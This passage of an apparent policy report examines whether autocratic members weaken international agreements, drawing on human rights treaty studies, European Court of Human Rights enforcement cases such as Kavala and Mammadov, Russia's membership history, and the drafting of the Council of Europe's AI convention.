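| Stable democracy | Hathaway: improvement on some measures, worse results for torture. Simmons: little to gain | Conduct was usually good already |
| State in transition | Simmons: improvement under about half the agreements | Democratisation may have caused the improvement |
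| Stable autocracy | Simmons: little or no benefit. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui: none among the most repressive states, even after 15 years | A treaty may have prevented worse abuses, which is hard to detect |

Hathaway found mixed results for full democracies, which she defined mostly as those with the highest possible democracy rating. Treaty members had less genocide than expected, better civil liberties under one agreement and more women in parliament, but also more torture than expected. When she included less complete democracies, only the genocide result remained favourable. Child labour is a clearer case. According to Chilton and Posner, Jana von Stein found that democracies that had ratified the international convention on minimum working ages had less of the work it prohibits.

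Two further studies suggest that a treaty's usefulness in states in transition depends on domestic institutions. Yonatan Lupu linked the covenant on civil and political rights to better conduct in countries where more groups in the legislature could block the government. Wade Cole found improvement where the civil service was competent enough to carry out reforms. A treaty does not create these institutions, and a government can weaken them after joining.

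The most secure finding is probably that ratification has no effect on very repressive autocracies. Simmons, one of the more optimistic researchers, expects no effect there, and Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui found none over a long period. The claim that ratification makes governments worse has held up much less well, because it depended on older scores and particular methods of calculation. Simmons's claim about the middle group remains plausible but unsettled. The section on treaty design covers a later review by Steven Hoffman and colleagues of 224 studies of treaties on many subjects.

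These results give some idea of what to expect from the human rights obligations in the Council of Europe's AI convention. Albania and Bosnia and Herzegovina, both borderline autocracies, resemble the countries in which Simmons found improvement. If their governments ratify the convention, people there could plausibly use it to challenge automated decisions. Georgia has been moving away from that group. In 2024 it passed a law that required organisations with substantial foreign funding to register as serving foreign interests, which puts pressure on the people who would bring such cases. If China ever joined, the studies suggest that membership would probably change little there.

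### Damage to other members

Nearly all the studies test whether ratification changes the government that ratifies. Critics of autocratic members worry more that insincere governments damage the treaty for everyone else, and the studies' methods would probably miss that damage even if it happened. If ten repressive governments joined a treaty that ten others already kept well, the average conduct of members would immediately become much worse because of the newcomers' bad records. To find out whether the newcomers had harmed the treaty, a researcher would have to follow the original ten and see whether they became careless, or whether citizens found the treaty less useful in court.

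Some evidence suggests that neglect of treaty duties could spread among members. Creamer and Simmons examined how members of the torture convention meet their duty to report to its committee, and found that whether a government submitted its reports depended heavily on what neighbouring countries did. Neighbours that ignore their deadlines might therefore make it easier for a government to ignore its own, though a few punctual members could also improve a whole region. They also found that more democratic governments, and new democracies in particular, wrote better reports, so lax autocracies had evidently not lowered every member's standards.

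Repressive governments have also sought influence over the bodies that judge them. Hafner-Burton's review describes a study of the UN Commission on Human Rights, a committee of governments that the Human Rights Council replaced in 2006. States with worse human rights records were more likely to win election to the commission, and according to the study, they probably sought seats to obstruct its work. The pattern reversed in more democratic regions. *Twilight or dark glasses?* accepts that the commission and its successor have had many bad members, but argues that this matters less than what people do with a treaty at home.

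However, the commission is imperfect evidence about treaties. UN member states elected its members, and a government could win a seat without having ratified any human rights treaty, so keeping repressive states out of the treaties would not have kept them off the commission.

Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui's account suggests that insincere members may even help. If nearly every government has ratified a treaty, no government can easily dismiss it as a peculiar Western idea, which helps campaigners everywhere. On this view, Guatemala's empty promise was useless to Guatemalans in the short run but made the treaty slightly harder for others to reject. Their statistics, which measure how many organisations people belonged to, do not test whether near-universal ratification made campaigns more effective.

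How much damage members can do probably depends on who judges compliance. The torture convention's members elect the experts on its committee, so a bloc of repressive governments could try to fill it with friendly candidates. But the experts serve in a personal capacity and do not vote on behalf of their governments. The AI convention's conference will consist of government representatives, so it will be more like the old UN commission.

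## How states carry out judgments of the European Court of Human Rights

The UN human rights treaties rely on committees whose findings a government can ignore, and ratifying them seems to change little in the most repressive states. The European Convention on Human Rights, which is separate from the Council of Europe's AI convention, is stricter. People who believe that a member state has violated their rights can take it to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg after trying the courts at home, and the state has a legal duty to carry out the Court's judgment. Every member of the Council of Europe must accept this, including autocracies such as Azerbaijan, Hungary and Türkiye. If a treaty with a court cannot hold those governments to their promises, the AI convention, which has no court, is unlikely to do better.

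The Court cannot itself free a prisoner or seize a government's money, so carrying out a judgment, which lawyers call executing it, depends on the state that lost the case and on pressure from the other governments.

### From judgment to closed case

Suppose police beat a prisoner, prosecutors refuse to investigate, and the Court finds a violation. The state must pay any compensation the Court awards, usually within three months. It must also undo the harm to the prisoner as far as it can, for example by reopening the investigation. If the beating was part of a wider problem, the state must change its law or practice so that the same thing does not happen to other prisoners.

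The Committee of Ministers supervises how states carry out judgments. Its members are the foreign ministers of the 46 member states, though their ambassadors usually attend. Within six months of a judgment becoming final, the government should send the Committee a plan with a timetable. Most cases go through standard supervision, in which the Committee mainly checks that the plan is adequate. Urgent cases, disputes between states and serious structural problems go into enhanced supervision, and the Committee debates some of these at its quarterly human rights meetings. Campaigners and national human rights bodies can write to the Committee to contradict a government's account, and they did so 225 times in 2025. When the Committee is satisfied, it closes the case with a final resolution.

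The Committee of Ministers calls a judgment a leading case if it reveals a new problem in a state's law or practice, and calls later judgments about the same problem repetitive cases. If ten more prisoners won cases about police beatings, the Committee could close each of those once the prisoner had received the money and any other remedy, but the leading case would stay open until the state had dealt with the beatings themselves. The Committee therefore warns in the Council of Europe's *19th Annual Report of the Committee of Ministers* (2026), which covers 2025, that closing repetitive cases does not reliably indicate progress. Closing a leading case does not always mean reform either, because some turn out to involve an isolated mistake that needs no change in the law.

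### What the Committee can do to a state that refuses

The mildest formal step is an interim resolution, a public decision that the Committee uses when there are serious problems carrying out a judgment. It carries no penalty, but it records the other governments' disapproval.

Since 2010, the Committee has also been able to start infringement proceedings under Article 46(4) of the European Convention. It first gives the state formal notice. If two-thirds of all members then agree, which now means 31 of 46, the Committee asks the Court whether the state has failed to carry out the judgment. If the Court finds that it has, the Committee considers what to do next. Neither body can fine the state for refusing. The EU's court can, and in 2024 it ordered Hungary to pay €200 million, plus €1 million for each further day of delay, for defying a ruling on asylum.

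As a last resort, the Council of Europe's founding statute allows the Committee to suspend a member that seriously violates the rule of law and human rights, ask it to withdraw, and end its membership if it does not. Greece's military government withdrew in 1969 to avoid suspension, and the country rejoined in 1974 after the regime fell. In 2020 the Council added a procedure through which the Committee, the Secretary General and the Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, can jointly put pressure on a state before its membership is at stake.

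A government weighing these steps can see that a further legal finding against it is much less severe than losing its membership. Two cases show how governments have behaved between those two steps.

### Mammadov v. Azerbaijan

Ilgar Mammadov, an opposition politician and blogger, planned to run for president of Azerbaijan in 2013. That January he visited Ismayilli, a town where riots had broken out, and published an account that contradicted the government's. Police arrested him in February, and a court later sentenced him to seven years in prison for helping to organise the disorder.

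In May 2014 the Court found that Azerbaijan had detained Ilgar Mammadov without reasonable suspicion, and that its real purpose was to silence or punish him for criticising the government. The second finding rests on Article 18 of the European Convention, which forbids states to restrict rights for purposes the Convention does not allow. A state cannot remedy this kind of detention by paying compensation while keeping the person in prison.

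Azerbaijan kept Mammadov in prison anyway. The Committee repeatedly called for his release and adopted interim resolutions, and in December 2017 it started the first infringement proceedings in the Court's history. In August 2018, while the Court was considering the case, an Azerbaijani appeal court released him conditionally. The Court ruled against Azerbaijan in May 2019. Azerbaijan's Supreme Court acquitted him in April 2020, and the Committee closed his case that September.

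The procedure may have worked, though slowly. Mammadov left prison more than four years after the judgment but only eight months after the referral. However, Azerbaijan's president had won another term in April 2018, which made an opposition politician less of a threat, and the timing fits both explanations.

Azerbaijan continued the practice behind the case. The Committee kept open a group of similar judgments won by other Azerbaijani critics, named after Anar Mammadli, who runs an election-monitoring organisation. Azerbaijani police arrested Mammadli again in April 2024. Azerbaijan sent the Committee only two submissions in 2025, the last on 18 March, and then stopped engaging with it. The Committee "deplored" the silence and repeatedly encouraged Azerbaijan to resume high-level talks. The Parliamentary Assembly had refused to seat Azerbaijan's delegation in 2024, partly because of its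 human rights record. That dispute may have contributed to the silence, although the Assembly does not supervise judgments.

### Kavala v. Türkiye

Osman Kavala is a Turkish businessman who helped set up many human rights and cultural organisations. Police detained him in October 2017 on suspicion of trying to overthrow the government through the Gezi Park protests of 2013 and of involvement in the attempted coup of 2016. In December 2019 the Court found, as it had in Mammadov's case, that Türkiye had detained him to silence him, and told it to release him immediately.

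An Istanbul court acquitted Kavala of the Gezi charges in February 2020, but the authorities detained him again the same day on a different accusation. The Committee started infringement proceedings in February 2022. In April a Turkish court convicted him of attempting to overthrow the government and sentenced him to life in prison without parole. In July the Court ruled that Türkiye had failed to carry out the 2019 judgment. Kavala stayed in prison through 2025, although the Committee examined his case at every meeting that year, both human rights and ordinary.

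In a third judgment, delivered on 25 August 2026, the Court held by 15 votes to 2 that Türkiye had violated Kavala's rights to liberty, a fair trial, free expression and free assembly to silence him. The European Court of Human Rights (2026) said that Türkiye must secure his release "at the earliest possible date" and that his conviction was to be regarded as null and void. The judges also described a systemic problem in which the authorities prosecute opponents, journalists and human rights defenders under loosely interpreted criminal laws, and the government can influence the courts.

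On 16 September, the Committee of Ministers gave Türkiye until 14 October to explain how it would release Osman Kavala, and pointed out that Turkish law already allows courts to reopen such a case (Council of Europe, *Kavala v. Türkiye (Application No. 28749/18)*, 2026). An Istanbul criminal court refused a retrial on 13 October (Deniz, *Osman Kavala'nın yeniden yargılanma talebi reddedildi*, 2026). In November, a second Istanbul court rejected his appeal on the ground that he had not exhausted his remedies in Türkiye (Bianet, *Yargı, AİHM'nin Osman Kavala'yı tahliye kararına uymayı bir kez daha reddetti*, 2026). The Strasbourg judges had already rejected that argument.

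The Committee had promised to consider further action by its meeting of 1 to 3 December. On 6 December Kavala was still in prison, more than nine years after his arrest. That day Bianet's *Osman Kavala’nın avukatlarından HSK'ya suç duyurusu, Bakanlığa başvuru* (2026) reported that his lawyers had filed a complaint against the judges with the council that disciplines them and had asked the justice ministry to have the refusals overturned.

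Turkish courts do not treat every judgment like this. In September 2023 the Court ruled in favour of Yüksel Yalçınkaya, a teacher whom Türkiye had convicted of terrorism mainly because he had allegedly used an encrypted messaging app. More than 2,500 people won similar cases in four judgments in 2025. According to the Turkish government's own figures, quoted in the Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Council of Europe presses Turkey to remedy rights violations in post-coup convictions* (2026), courts had granted 1,499 of 1,598 requests for a retrial. Only 24 of the reopened cases had ended in a final acquittal by October 2026. The centre, founded by exiled Turkish journalists, presents this as a failure, but the other 1,475 cases were still before the courts, so the low number reflects slow proceedings rather than refusals to acquit.

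The judgments on Selahattin Demirtaş, a former leader of a pro-Kurdish opposition party, fall somewhere between the two. By September 2026 Türkiye had released all the politicians in that group of cases except Demirtaş and his former co-leader Figen Yüksekdağ. In the Council of Europe's *Selahattin Demirtaş (No. 2) group v. Turkey (Application No. 14305/17)* (2026), the Committee urged Türkiye to free them by any available means, including a new law on Kurdish militants' offences that will take effect only after the militants disarm. If that law frees them, the peace process will probably have contributed more to their release than the Court's judgments.

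Türkiye seems to comply with the Court's judgments when doing so is merely tedious, and to resist when it would free a prominent opponent. President Erdoğan has attacked Kavala in public and in 2021 threatened to expel ten ambassadors who had called for his release, so freeing him now would mean backing down personally. Azerbaijan's president had less to lose by releasing Mammadov. Both cases went through the same infringement procedure, which suggests that its effect depends heavily on how much the ruler minds losing.

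The Committee could threaten Türkiye with exclusion. The Assembly concluded in 2023 that Kavala's case justified starting the joint procedure. But if Türkiye left, Kavala would probably stay in prison, the 1,475 people waiting for their retrials to end would lose the Committee's supervision in practice, and other Turks would soon lose the right to complain to the Court.

### How many judgments are waiting

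At the end of 2025 the Committee was supervising 3,889 cases against member states and 3,025 against Russia, which the Council of Europe had excluded in 2022. Russia's share was almost 44%. During the year the Committee closed 949 cases, all against members, and received 921 new ones against them. It closed 194 leading cases, up from 161 in 2024, but the number pending against members still rose from 1,149 to 1,162. About 45% of those had been pending for more than five years.

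The Committee closed 146 Romanian cases during the year, more than for any other member, which left 287 pending. It closed seven cases against Azerbaijan, which still had 397 pending. Romania's improvement was partly luck, since the Court sent only 22 new cases against it, compared with 51 the year before. But the number of its leading cases also fell by 27, so some of the progress must have involved more than payments. The Committee also closed 97 Ukrainian cases, 11 of them leading, in the fourth year of a full-scale war.

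The table lists the ten members with the most pending cases at the end of 2024. These totals come from *Implementation of judgments of the European Court of Human Rights* (Efstathiou, 2025), a report to the Parliamentary Assembly by a Cypriot member of parliament. The final column gives the number of cases in which a state had not fully confirmed payment by 25 March 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *Information relating to payment awaited or information received incomplete* (2026).

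| State | V-Dem class, 2025 | Cases pending, end of 2024 | Payment unconfirmed, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | Autocracy | 842 | 433 |
| Türkiye | Autocracy | 440 | 98 |
| Romania | Democracy | 411 | 54 |
| Azerbaijan | Autocracy | 329 | 179 |
| Italy | Democracy | 310 | 123 |
| Hungary | Autocracy | 198 | 12 |
| Bulgaria | Democracy | 164 | 16 |
| Moldova | Democracy | 163 | 9 |
| Poland | Democracy | 147 | 28 |
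| Georgia | Autocracy | 73 | 6 |

Half of the ten are autocracies, although autocracies make up less than a fifth of the membership. Italy's place near the top shows that slow courts and weak administration can also put a state on the list. Ukraine's payment delays are largely a result of the war.

Hungary is a better guide to how a reluctant government complies. It had very few unconfirmed payments to people who won cases. Yet 74% of the leading judgments against it from the previous ten years were still pending in January 2025, the highest share in the EU, according to *Justice Delayed and Justice Denied*, a report by Democracy Reporting International and the European Implementation Network, which campaigns for states to carry out judgments. The two organisations think the Hungarian government refused reforms on issues that won it votes, such as restrictions on minorities, and made only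 cosmetic changes in response to judgments on judicial independence. Paying the winner of a case is much easier for a government than making such reforms.

The share for the EU as a whole was 45.7%, up from 37.5% in the first edition of the report, in 2021. Across all the states whose judgments the Committee supervises, including Russia, it was 49.75%. Efstathiou reports that states have carried out over 79% of all the Court's rulings. The figures are compatible because his includes repetitive cases and goes back decades, while the network counts only recent judgments that usually require reform. People can therefore cite accurate figures to argue either that the system works or that it is collapsing.

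A state with a pending judgment may have already passed the necessary law and be waiting for the Committee to confirm that it works. Italy adopted urgent legislation after a judgment about toxic waste dumping near Naples, and that case remains open. The ten-year share also treats old and new judgments alike. If one state lost ten leading cases last year and another lost ten cases nine years ago, and each has five pending, both score 50%, although the first resolved five cases quickly and the second has left five unresolved for nearly a decade. The European Implementation Network warns in *Countries* that a country such as Denmark can have a high share simply because it has lost very few cases.

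A closed case does not always mean that the state has fixed the underlying problem. The network has urged the Committee not to close complex cases until the state has shown that the problem is gone.

### Letting Russia in

The Council of Europe's debate over admitting Russia was much like the one governments are now having over including autocracies in AI agreements. Russia applied to join in 1992. In 1994, lawyers studying the country at the Parliamentary Assembly's request concluded that its legal system did not meet the Council's standards. The Assembly suspended the application in February 1995 because of the war in Chechnya, then resumed considering it later that year, before the war had ended.

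Supporters of admission conceded that Russia fell short of the Council's standards. They argued that the Council could influence Russia better as a member, that isolating it would help Russian nationalists and communists, and that ordinary Russians would gain access to the Court. Opponents replied that admitting a state in the middle of a brutal war would lead every other applicant to think the standards were negotiable. The Assembly voted in favour in January 1996, by 164 votes to 35 with 15 abstentions, and Russia joined the following month. Peter Leuprecht, the Council's deputy secretary general, left his post in 1997 in protest at what he saw as lowered standards.

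When Russia joined the Council of Europe, it made a long list of promises, including to ratify the European Convention within a year and abolish the death penalty within three. It ratified the Convention in 1998. It signed the protocol on the death penalty in 1997 but never ratified it. Even though Russia had not ratified the protocol, its Constitutional Court extended a ban on death sentences in 2009, partly because signing obliged Russia not to act against the protocol's purpose.

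Later events partly supported both sides of the argument. Russians brought tens of thousands of complaints. After a 2009 judgment on the state's failure to pay court-ordered debts, Russia created a way for people to claim compensation at home, and in 2020 it did the same for bad prison conditions. The judgments on Chechnya had less effect. From 2005 the Court repeatedly held Russia responsible for killings and disappearances there. Russia generally paid the families but rarely prosecuted anyone, and the Committee still has the leading case, *Khashiyev and Akayeva*, on its list.

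In 2015 Russia gave its Constitutional Court the power to declare judgments of the European Court of Human Rights unenforceable. In 2017 the Constitutional Court blocked payment of nearly €1.9 billion to former shareholders of Yukos, an oil company the government had broken up. Russia now owes more than €3 billion, including interest, on the European Court's awards. The Yukos award probably makes up most of that debt, since all the European Court's awards against Russia from 2016 to 2025 total only about €371 million.

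### What the Committee closed before and after exclusion

The Committee expelled Russia on 16 March 2022, three weeks after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Russia stopped being a party to the European Convention six months later. The Council of Europe's annual figures allow a simple before-and-after comparison.

| Year | New judgments against Russia | Cases closed | Leading cases among them |
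|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 283 | 261 | 4 |
| 2017 | 370 | 254 | 14 |
| 2018 | 281 | 385 | 18 |
| 2019 | 240 | 162 | 13 |
| 2020 | 218 | 92 | 11 |
| 2021 | 267 | 133 | 3 |
| 2022 | 413 | 3 | 1 |
| 2023 | 214 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 301 | 0 | 0 |
| 2025 | 158 | 0 | 0 |

Closures fell from 1,287 over six years to three, and then to none. This drop exaggerates how well the system worked before Russia's exclusion, because only 63 of the 1,287, about 5%, were leading cases. The rest were repetitive, and the Committee could close those after Russia had paid the applicants and provided any other individual remedy. Russia therefore fully resolved at most about 63 problems in those years, and some of the 63 may have been isolated mistakes that needed no reform. But the count misses partial reforms in cases that stayed open.

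The Committee's practice also affected the total. In 2017 it began to close repetitive cases more systematically once the individual applicants had their remedy, without waiting for the wider reform. That probably helps explain the peak of 385 in 2018, but not the general level, because the Committee had already closed 261 Russian cases in 2016.

The decline also began before exclusion. Closures fell by more than half between 2018 and 2019, and the Committee closed only three leading cases in 2021. Even without the invasion, the 2022 figures might have been low, though surely not zero.

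The Council of Europe's *Russia ceases to be party to the European Convention on Human Rights* (2022) reports that Russia still had 2,129 judgments to carry out in September 2022, and that 17,450 complaints were waiting at the Court. Despite its expulsion, Russia remains legally bound by judgments on anything it did before 16 September 2022. But its authorities stopped communicating with the Committee in March 2022, and in June the parliament passed laws against carrying out judgments that had become final after 15 March. About two-thirds of the cases now pending had become final before the expulsion, so the expulsion did not cause most of the backlog.

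The Court's first judgment on facial recognition came too late to be of much use. In July 2023 the judges found that Russia had violated the rights of Nikolay Glukhin, a peaceful protester whom Moscow police had identified online and then tracked down in the metro, apparently with facial recognition cameras. If Russia had still been a member, the Committee could at least have demanded limits on the cameras. As it is, under Russian law, officials must disregard the judgment.

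Russia's departure benefited the other members, who no longer have to work alongside a government that was waging war on one of them or let it vote on their decisions. The Council has since set up a register of war damage in Ukraine and agreed with Kyiv to create a special tribunal for the crime of aggression, both of which would have been difficult with a Russian minister in the Committee. The Committee still issues decisions on Russian cases and forwards them to the UN, where Russia remains a member.

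Russia is an imperfect test of exclusion because the war and the expulsion happened together. A government that had decided to invade its neighbour and jail people for talking about it might have stopped carrying out judgments even as a member. But the evidence is reasonably clear that exclusion has not made Russia comply, and that it ended the modest benefits, mostly compensation, that individual Russians were still getting.

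### Did defiance spread?

The European Implementation Network asserts, but does not test, that when governments ignore the Court without consequences, others learn that compliance is optional. This is the critics' main fear about autocratic members. The rise in the EU's share of pending judgments is weak evidence for it. Each year the Committee has received more leading cases against EU states than it has closed, and new cases are generally easier to resolve than old ones, so the hardest cases would accumulate even if no government became more defiant.

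Defiance of the Court does not seem to have spread widely. Six states account for about 65% of the cases pending against members, and several governments carried out judgments despite having watched Russia, Azerbaijan and Türkiye defy the Court for years. Denmark, Sweden, Finland and Estonia had very good records of carrying out judgments at the end of 2024. The Czech Republic kept a solid record during a surge of new judgments, after giving a single office the authority to coordinate its response. Lithuania changed its law within two years of losing a case about a children's book with same-sex couples.

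Excuses for defying the Court have spread between states, but not always from autocracies to democracies. When Russia's Constitutional Court claimed the right to reject Strasbourg judgments in 2015, it cited German, Italian and British rulings that had limited the Court's authority, though the German judges had meant something much narrower. In 2021 and 2022 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal, packed with the ruling party's appointees, declared that parts of the right to a fair trial, as Strasbourg interpreted it, conflicted with the Polish constitution. Poland was a democracy at the time, and its government had its own reasons to resist judgments about its judges.

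Britain's refusal to let prisoners vote may have done more damage than such a narrow issue suggests, because it gave other governments a respectable precedent for resisting the Court. Britain held out for 13 years, and the Committee ended the dispute in 2018 after Britain agreed to let a small number of prisoners on temporary release vote, which left the ban almost intact.

The evidence that reluctant members weakened the Court itself is firmer. Protocol 14, a reform that let the Court deal with simple cases faster, needed ratification by every member. All but Russia had ratified it by the end of 2006, and Russia held out until 2010. The protocol also created infringement proceedings, which the Committee later used against Azerbaijan and Türkiye, so a member with a poor record delayed their introduction by several years.

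Russia also put financial pressure on the Council. The Assembly had suspended the Russian delegation's voting rights after the annexation of Crimea in 2014, and in 2017 Russia stopped paying its contribution to the Council's budget. In 2019 the Assembly changed its rules and let the delegation return with full rights, although Russia still held Crimea. Supporters of the change had a serious reason, which was to preserve Russians' access to the Court, but Russia made no concessions in return.

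When states don't carry out judgments, the Court hears the same complaints again and has less time for new ones. Efstathiou calculates that in 84% of the judgments finding a violation over five years, the Court had already identified the same problem in the same state. One of his clients went to prison in Cyprus at 17 after a trial that the Court later condemned, but the client had served more than six years and left prison before the judgment came. Efstathiou partly blames the backlog that other states created by not carrying out judgments, though nobody can show how much faster the case would have moved without it.

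The judges may have become more cautious too. The political scientists Øyvind Stiansen and Erik Voeten found in 2020 that the Court had grown more restrained towards established democracies whose governments had become critical of it. If so, the Court changed under pressure from democracies, whose support it most needs, rather than from the states with the worst records.

Compliance can also spread. In a 2014 study of gay and transgender rights, Voeten and Laurence Helfer, a law professor, found that a judgment against one country made other European countries more likely to adopt the same reform, even though the judgment did not bind them. This happened despite Russia's defiance of the Court's rulings on gay rights. That is easier to explain if governments pay more attention to whether their own courts and voters take the Court seriously than to what the least compliant member is doing.

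Azerbaijan may now be a harder test than Russia. The war clearly caused Russia's isolation, so other governments could treat it as an exception. Azerbaijan has stopped answering but keeps its seat on the Committee and its vote on other states' cases. If Türkiye or Georgia also stopped answering and kept their seats, there would be much better evidence than there is today that defiance spreads.

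## How wide membership changes what a treaty says

Russia damaged the European Court of Human Rights after joining, by delaying a reform and withholding money. A reluctant government may also weaken an agreement earlier, during drafting, so that a treaty with many members requires less of them than one among a few willing states. Political scientists disagree about how often this happens. When recent AI texts were drafted, the governments that wanted weaker terms were often democracies.

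### Promises that are easy to keep

Governments keep most of their treaties, and in the early 1990s several scholars concluded that penalties had little to do with it. They blamed most breaches on vague wording, weak administration or unexpected changes, and recommended help and discussion instead of punishment. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, objected that governments choose which treaties to make and usually choose undemanding ones. In their analogy, a school board member decides that rehearsals are useless because her district's orchestras, whose rehearsals were cut, make about as few mistakes in concert as those in a rival district that kept its music funding. But her district's orchestras may have switched to easier music.

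Suppose a country emits 100 tonnes of a pollutant a year and would cut this to 80 without any treaty. If a treaty requires 80, the country complies, but the treaty has not reduced its emissions. If the treaty requires 50 and the country gets down to 60, it is in breach, but it emits 20 tonnes less than it would have without the treaty.

Downs and colleagues found many treaties that required little of their members. The SALT II arms agreement of 1979 allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to increase their nuclear weapons by 50 to 70%. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before countries ratified the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that required them. Mediterranean governments reached consensus on a plan against pollution by removing any meaningful limit on dumping, and pollution then increased.

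They also calculated how much punishment a stricter treaty needs. In their example, two countries each charge tariffs of 100%, and each can punish cheating by raising its tariffs again. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% will hold if the punishment lasts two rounds. A cut of 37.19% needs a permanent punishment, and no punishment can sustain a deeper cut. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty.

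One solution is to admit only states that will seldom need to cheat, so that members can set and enforce a stricter rule. Downs and colleagues thought this might explain why many of the most demanding agreements have few members, but they did not claim to have proved it. They wrote "We do not know" about whether governments really have to choose between solving a problem and building a wide community of states.

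### When members can have different duties

Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, argued that the trade-off between wide membership and strict rules depends on all members having to follow the same rule, which is often not the case. Imagine eleven states, ranked from the one that wants the least pollution to the one that wants the most, voting on a single limit. If all eleven vote, the preference of the sixth state, the middle one, wins. If only the five cleanest join, the third state's preference wins, and the limit is stricter. But many treaties set a different limit for each member, as the Kyoto Protocol on climate change did.

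Gilligan then built a model in which one state proposes a separate limit for each member. In his example, four states would each emit 1 unit without a treaty, and a more reluctant fifth state would emit 2.

| | Proposing state | Each of the three other keen states | Reluctant state | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Treaty without the reluctant state | 0.465 | 0.333 | 2 | 3.465 |
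| Treaty with all five | 0.514 | 0.11 | 1.34 | 2.182 |

The reluctant state cuts its pollution by only a third, but the others benefit from this, and in return three of them accept much tighter limits than they would have if it had stayed out. So the wider treaty also requires deeper cuts from most of its keen members.

The result depends on two assumptions that critics of autocratic members would reject. The first, which Gilligan admits is a limitation, is that no treaty takes effect until every invited state accepts. The reluctant state joins only because of this rule, since it would otherwise do better to stay out and benefit from the others' cuts without making its own. The second assumption is that members can detect and punish cheating well enough to deter it.

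Some AI rules could vary between members in this way. A treaty could, for example, give each country its own limit on the computing power used to train models. A complete ban cannot vary, because everyone's limit is zero. Human rights rules are also poorly suited to variation, since a treaty that allowed one government more surveillance than another would abandon the idea that people everywhere have the same rights. Gilligan's argument for wide membership therefore applies better to safety than to rights, as does the remedy of giving members different duties, which a later section covers.

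Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue that large groups of states have the most trouble agreeing on demanding terms in their first trade deal, because their interests differ so much. They expect the trade-off between wide membership and demanding terms to disappear in follow-up deals. If AI agreements work similarly, autocracies would weaken a text more by helping to write it than by joining later.

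### Evidence from environmental treaties

Bernauer and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma?*, tested whether demanding treaties attract fewer members. They collected 211 global environmental treaties and protocols that any country could join, each of which had between 1 and 180 ratifications by 2006. They then estimated how features such as numerical targets, monitoring or enforcement affected the number of ratifications, allowing for each treaty's subject and how long it had been open.

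Treaties with specific numerical targets had 30% fewer ratifications than similar treaties without them. Monitoring and enforcement made no statistically significant difference. Treaties with procedures for settling disputes had 29% more ratifications. Treaties that offered help to developing countries had more than seven times as many, although some of that gap may be because they are often large UN treaties that governments expect everyone to join.

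The results were similar when Bernauer and colleagues looked at democracies and autocracies separately. Autocracies did not seem to avoid treaties with monitoring more than democracies did. This is mildly encouraging for those who want autocracies to accept checks on AI, but much of the monitoring in environmental treaties may be too weak to worry any government. Measuring river pollution also threatens a ruler less than inspecting how the police use facial recognition.

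Bernauer and colleagues acknowledge a larger gap in their study. It covers finished treaties, but governments weaken texts during negotiations. Suppose ten governments object to a strict inspection clause, the negotiators delete it, and the ten governments ratify. The data would then contain a treaty with many members and no inspection clause, but no record of the deletion. Bernauer and colleagues think they have probably underestimated how much specific targets deter governments. Finding out how wide membership changes a text would require studying its drafting.

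### How much weakening is worth accepting?

Even if autocracies weaken a treaty, it may reduce more danger than a stronger treaty without them because it covers more of the risk. Suppose democracies account for 70% of the risk from some AI activity and autocracies for 30%. If only the democracies adopt a rule of strength 8 on a ten-point scale, and they fully comply, the rule scores 70% of 8, or 5.6. If bringing in the autocracies lowers the strength to 6, the rule scores 4.2 from the democracies, plus 1.8 multiplied by the share of the rule that the autocracies follow.

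The wide treaty is worth 6.0 if the autocracies keep all of the rule, which is more than the club is worth, and 5.1 if they keep half, which is less. The two are worth the same if the autocracies keep 78% of the rule.

Leakage reduces the value of the club's rule to 4.48 if companies move a fifth of the restricted work to countries outside the club. The wide treaty is then worth more as long as the autocracies comply with more than 16% of the rule. The table repeats the calculation for treaties that the negotiators weaken by larger or smaller amounts.

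| Strength of the wide treaty (the club's is 8) | Compliance needed without leakage | Compliance needed if leakage removes a fifth of the club's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | The wide treaty cannot win | 65% |
| 6 | 78% | 16% |
| 7 | 33% | The wide treaty wins at any level |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern helps to distinguish rights duties from safety duties. Most rights duties cause hardly any leakage, because a government that uses an algorithm to deny its own citizens benefits is not doing so for companies that have left a stricter country. The higher threshold therefore applies, and research on human rights treaties suggests that stable autocracies will fall far short of it. A wide treaty that weakened rights duties would therefore usually be worse than a narrow, stricter one. Companies can avoid safety duties by moving computing and research abroad, so for these duties a wide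 treaty could be better even if autocracies broke most of their promises.

This result depends on two assumptions. The first is that "compliance" counts only changes the treaty causes, since an autocracy that was already doing what the rule requires adds nothing. The second is that democracies keep their promises whatever the autocracies do. If cheating by autocracies led democracies to keep only 90% of the rule, the wide treaty of strength 6 would be worth at most 5.58, and without leakage it could never beat the club.

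### Who weakened the AI convention?

The Council of Europe's AI convention lets each state choose how to deal with private companies and does not require any state to cover national security. Democracies demanded both provisions, according to the fullest account of the negotiations, by Hoxtell (2025) in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*. If autocracies were to blame for weak treaties, we would expect the demands to have come from them.

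Few powerful autocracies could have influenced the text. Russia lost its seat in the Council of Europe in March 2022, a month before the drafting committee first met. China and India took no part in the drafting. Eleven states from outside the Council did, and of these, only Mexico is now an autocracy by V-Dem's measure.

The United States made the private-company option its condition for joining. Its officials said from the start that they could accept binding rules only on the government's own use of AI, including work that contractors do for it. Congress had passed no general AI law, and President Biden's executive order on AI applied mostly to federal agencies. The Americans therefore proposed that the treaty leave out private companies unless a state chose to include them. The European Commission, which negotiated for the EU, wanted companies covered unless a state chose to exempt them.

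Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom sided with the United States, according to the Global Governance Institute's *The Council of Europe’s draft AI Treaty*. V-Dem classed all five countries as democracies. The four from outside Europe had no vote but could refuse to join. Akin's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024) reported that the five were threatening not to sign if the treaty applied to private companies, and that the talks had reached a stalemate. The Council's secretariat had tolerated the American proposal because it wanted wide membership, according to Euractiv's *EU’s AI ambitions at risk* (2023).

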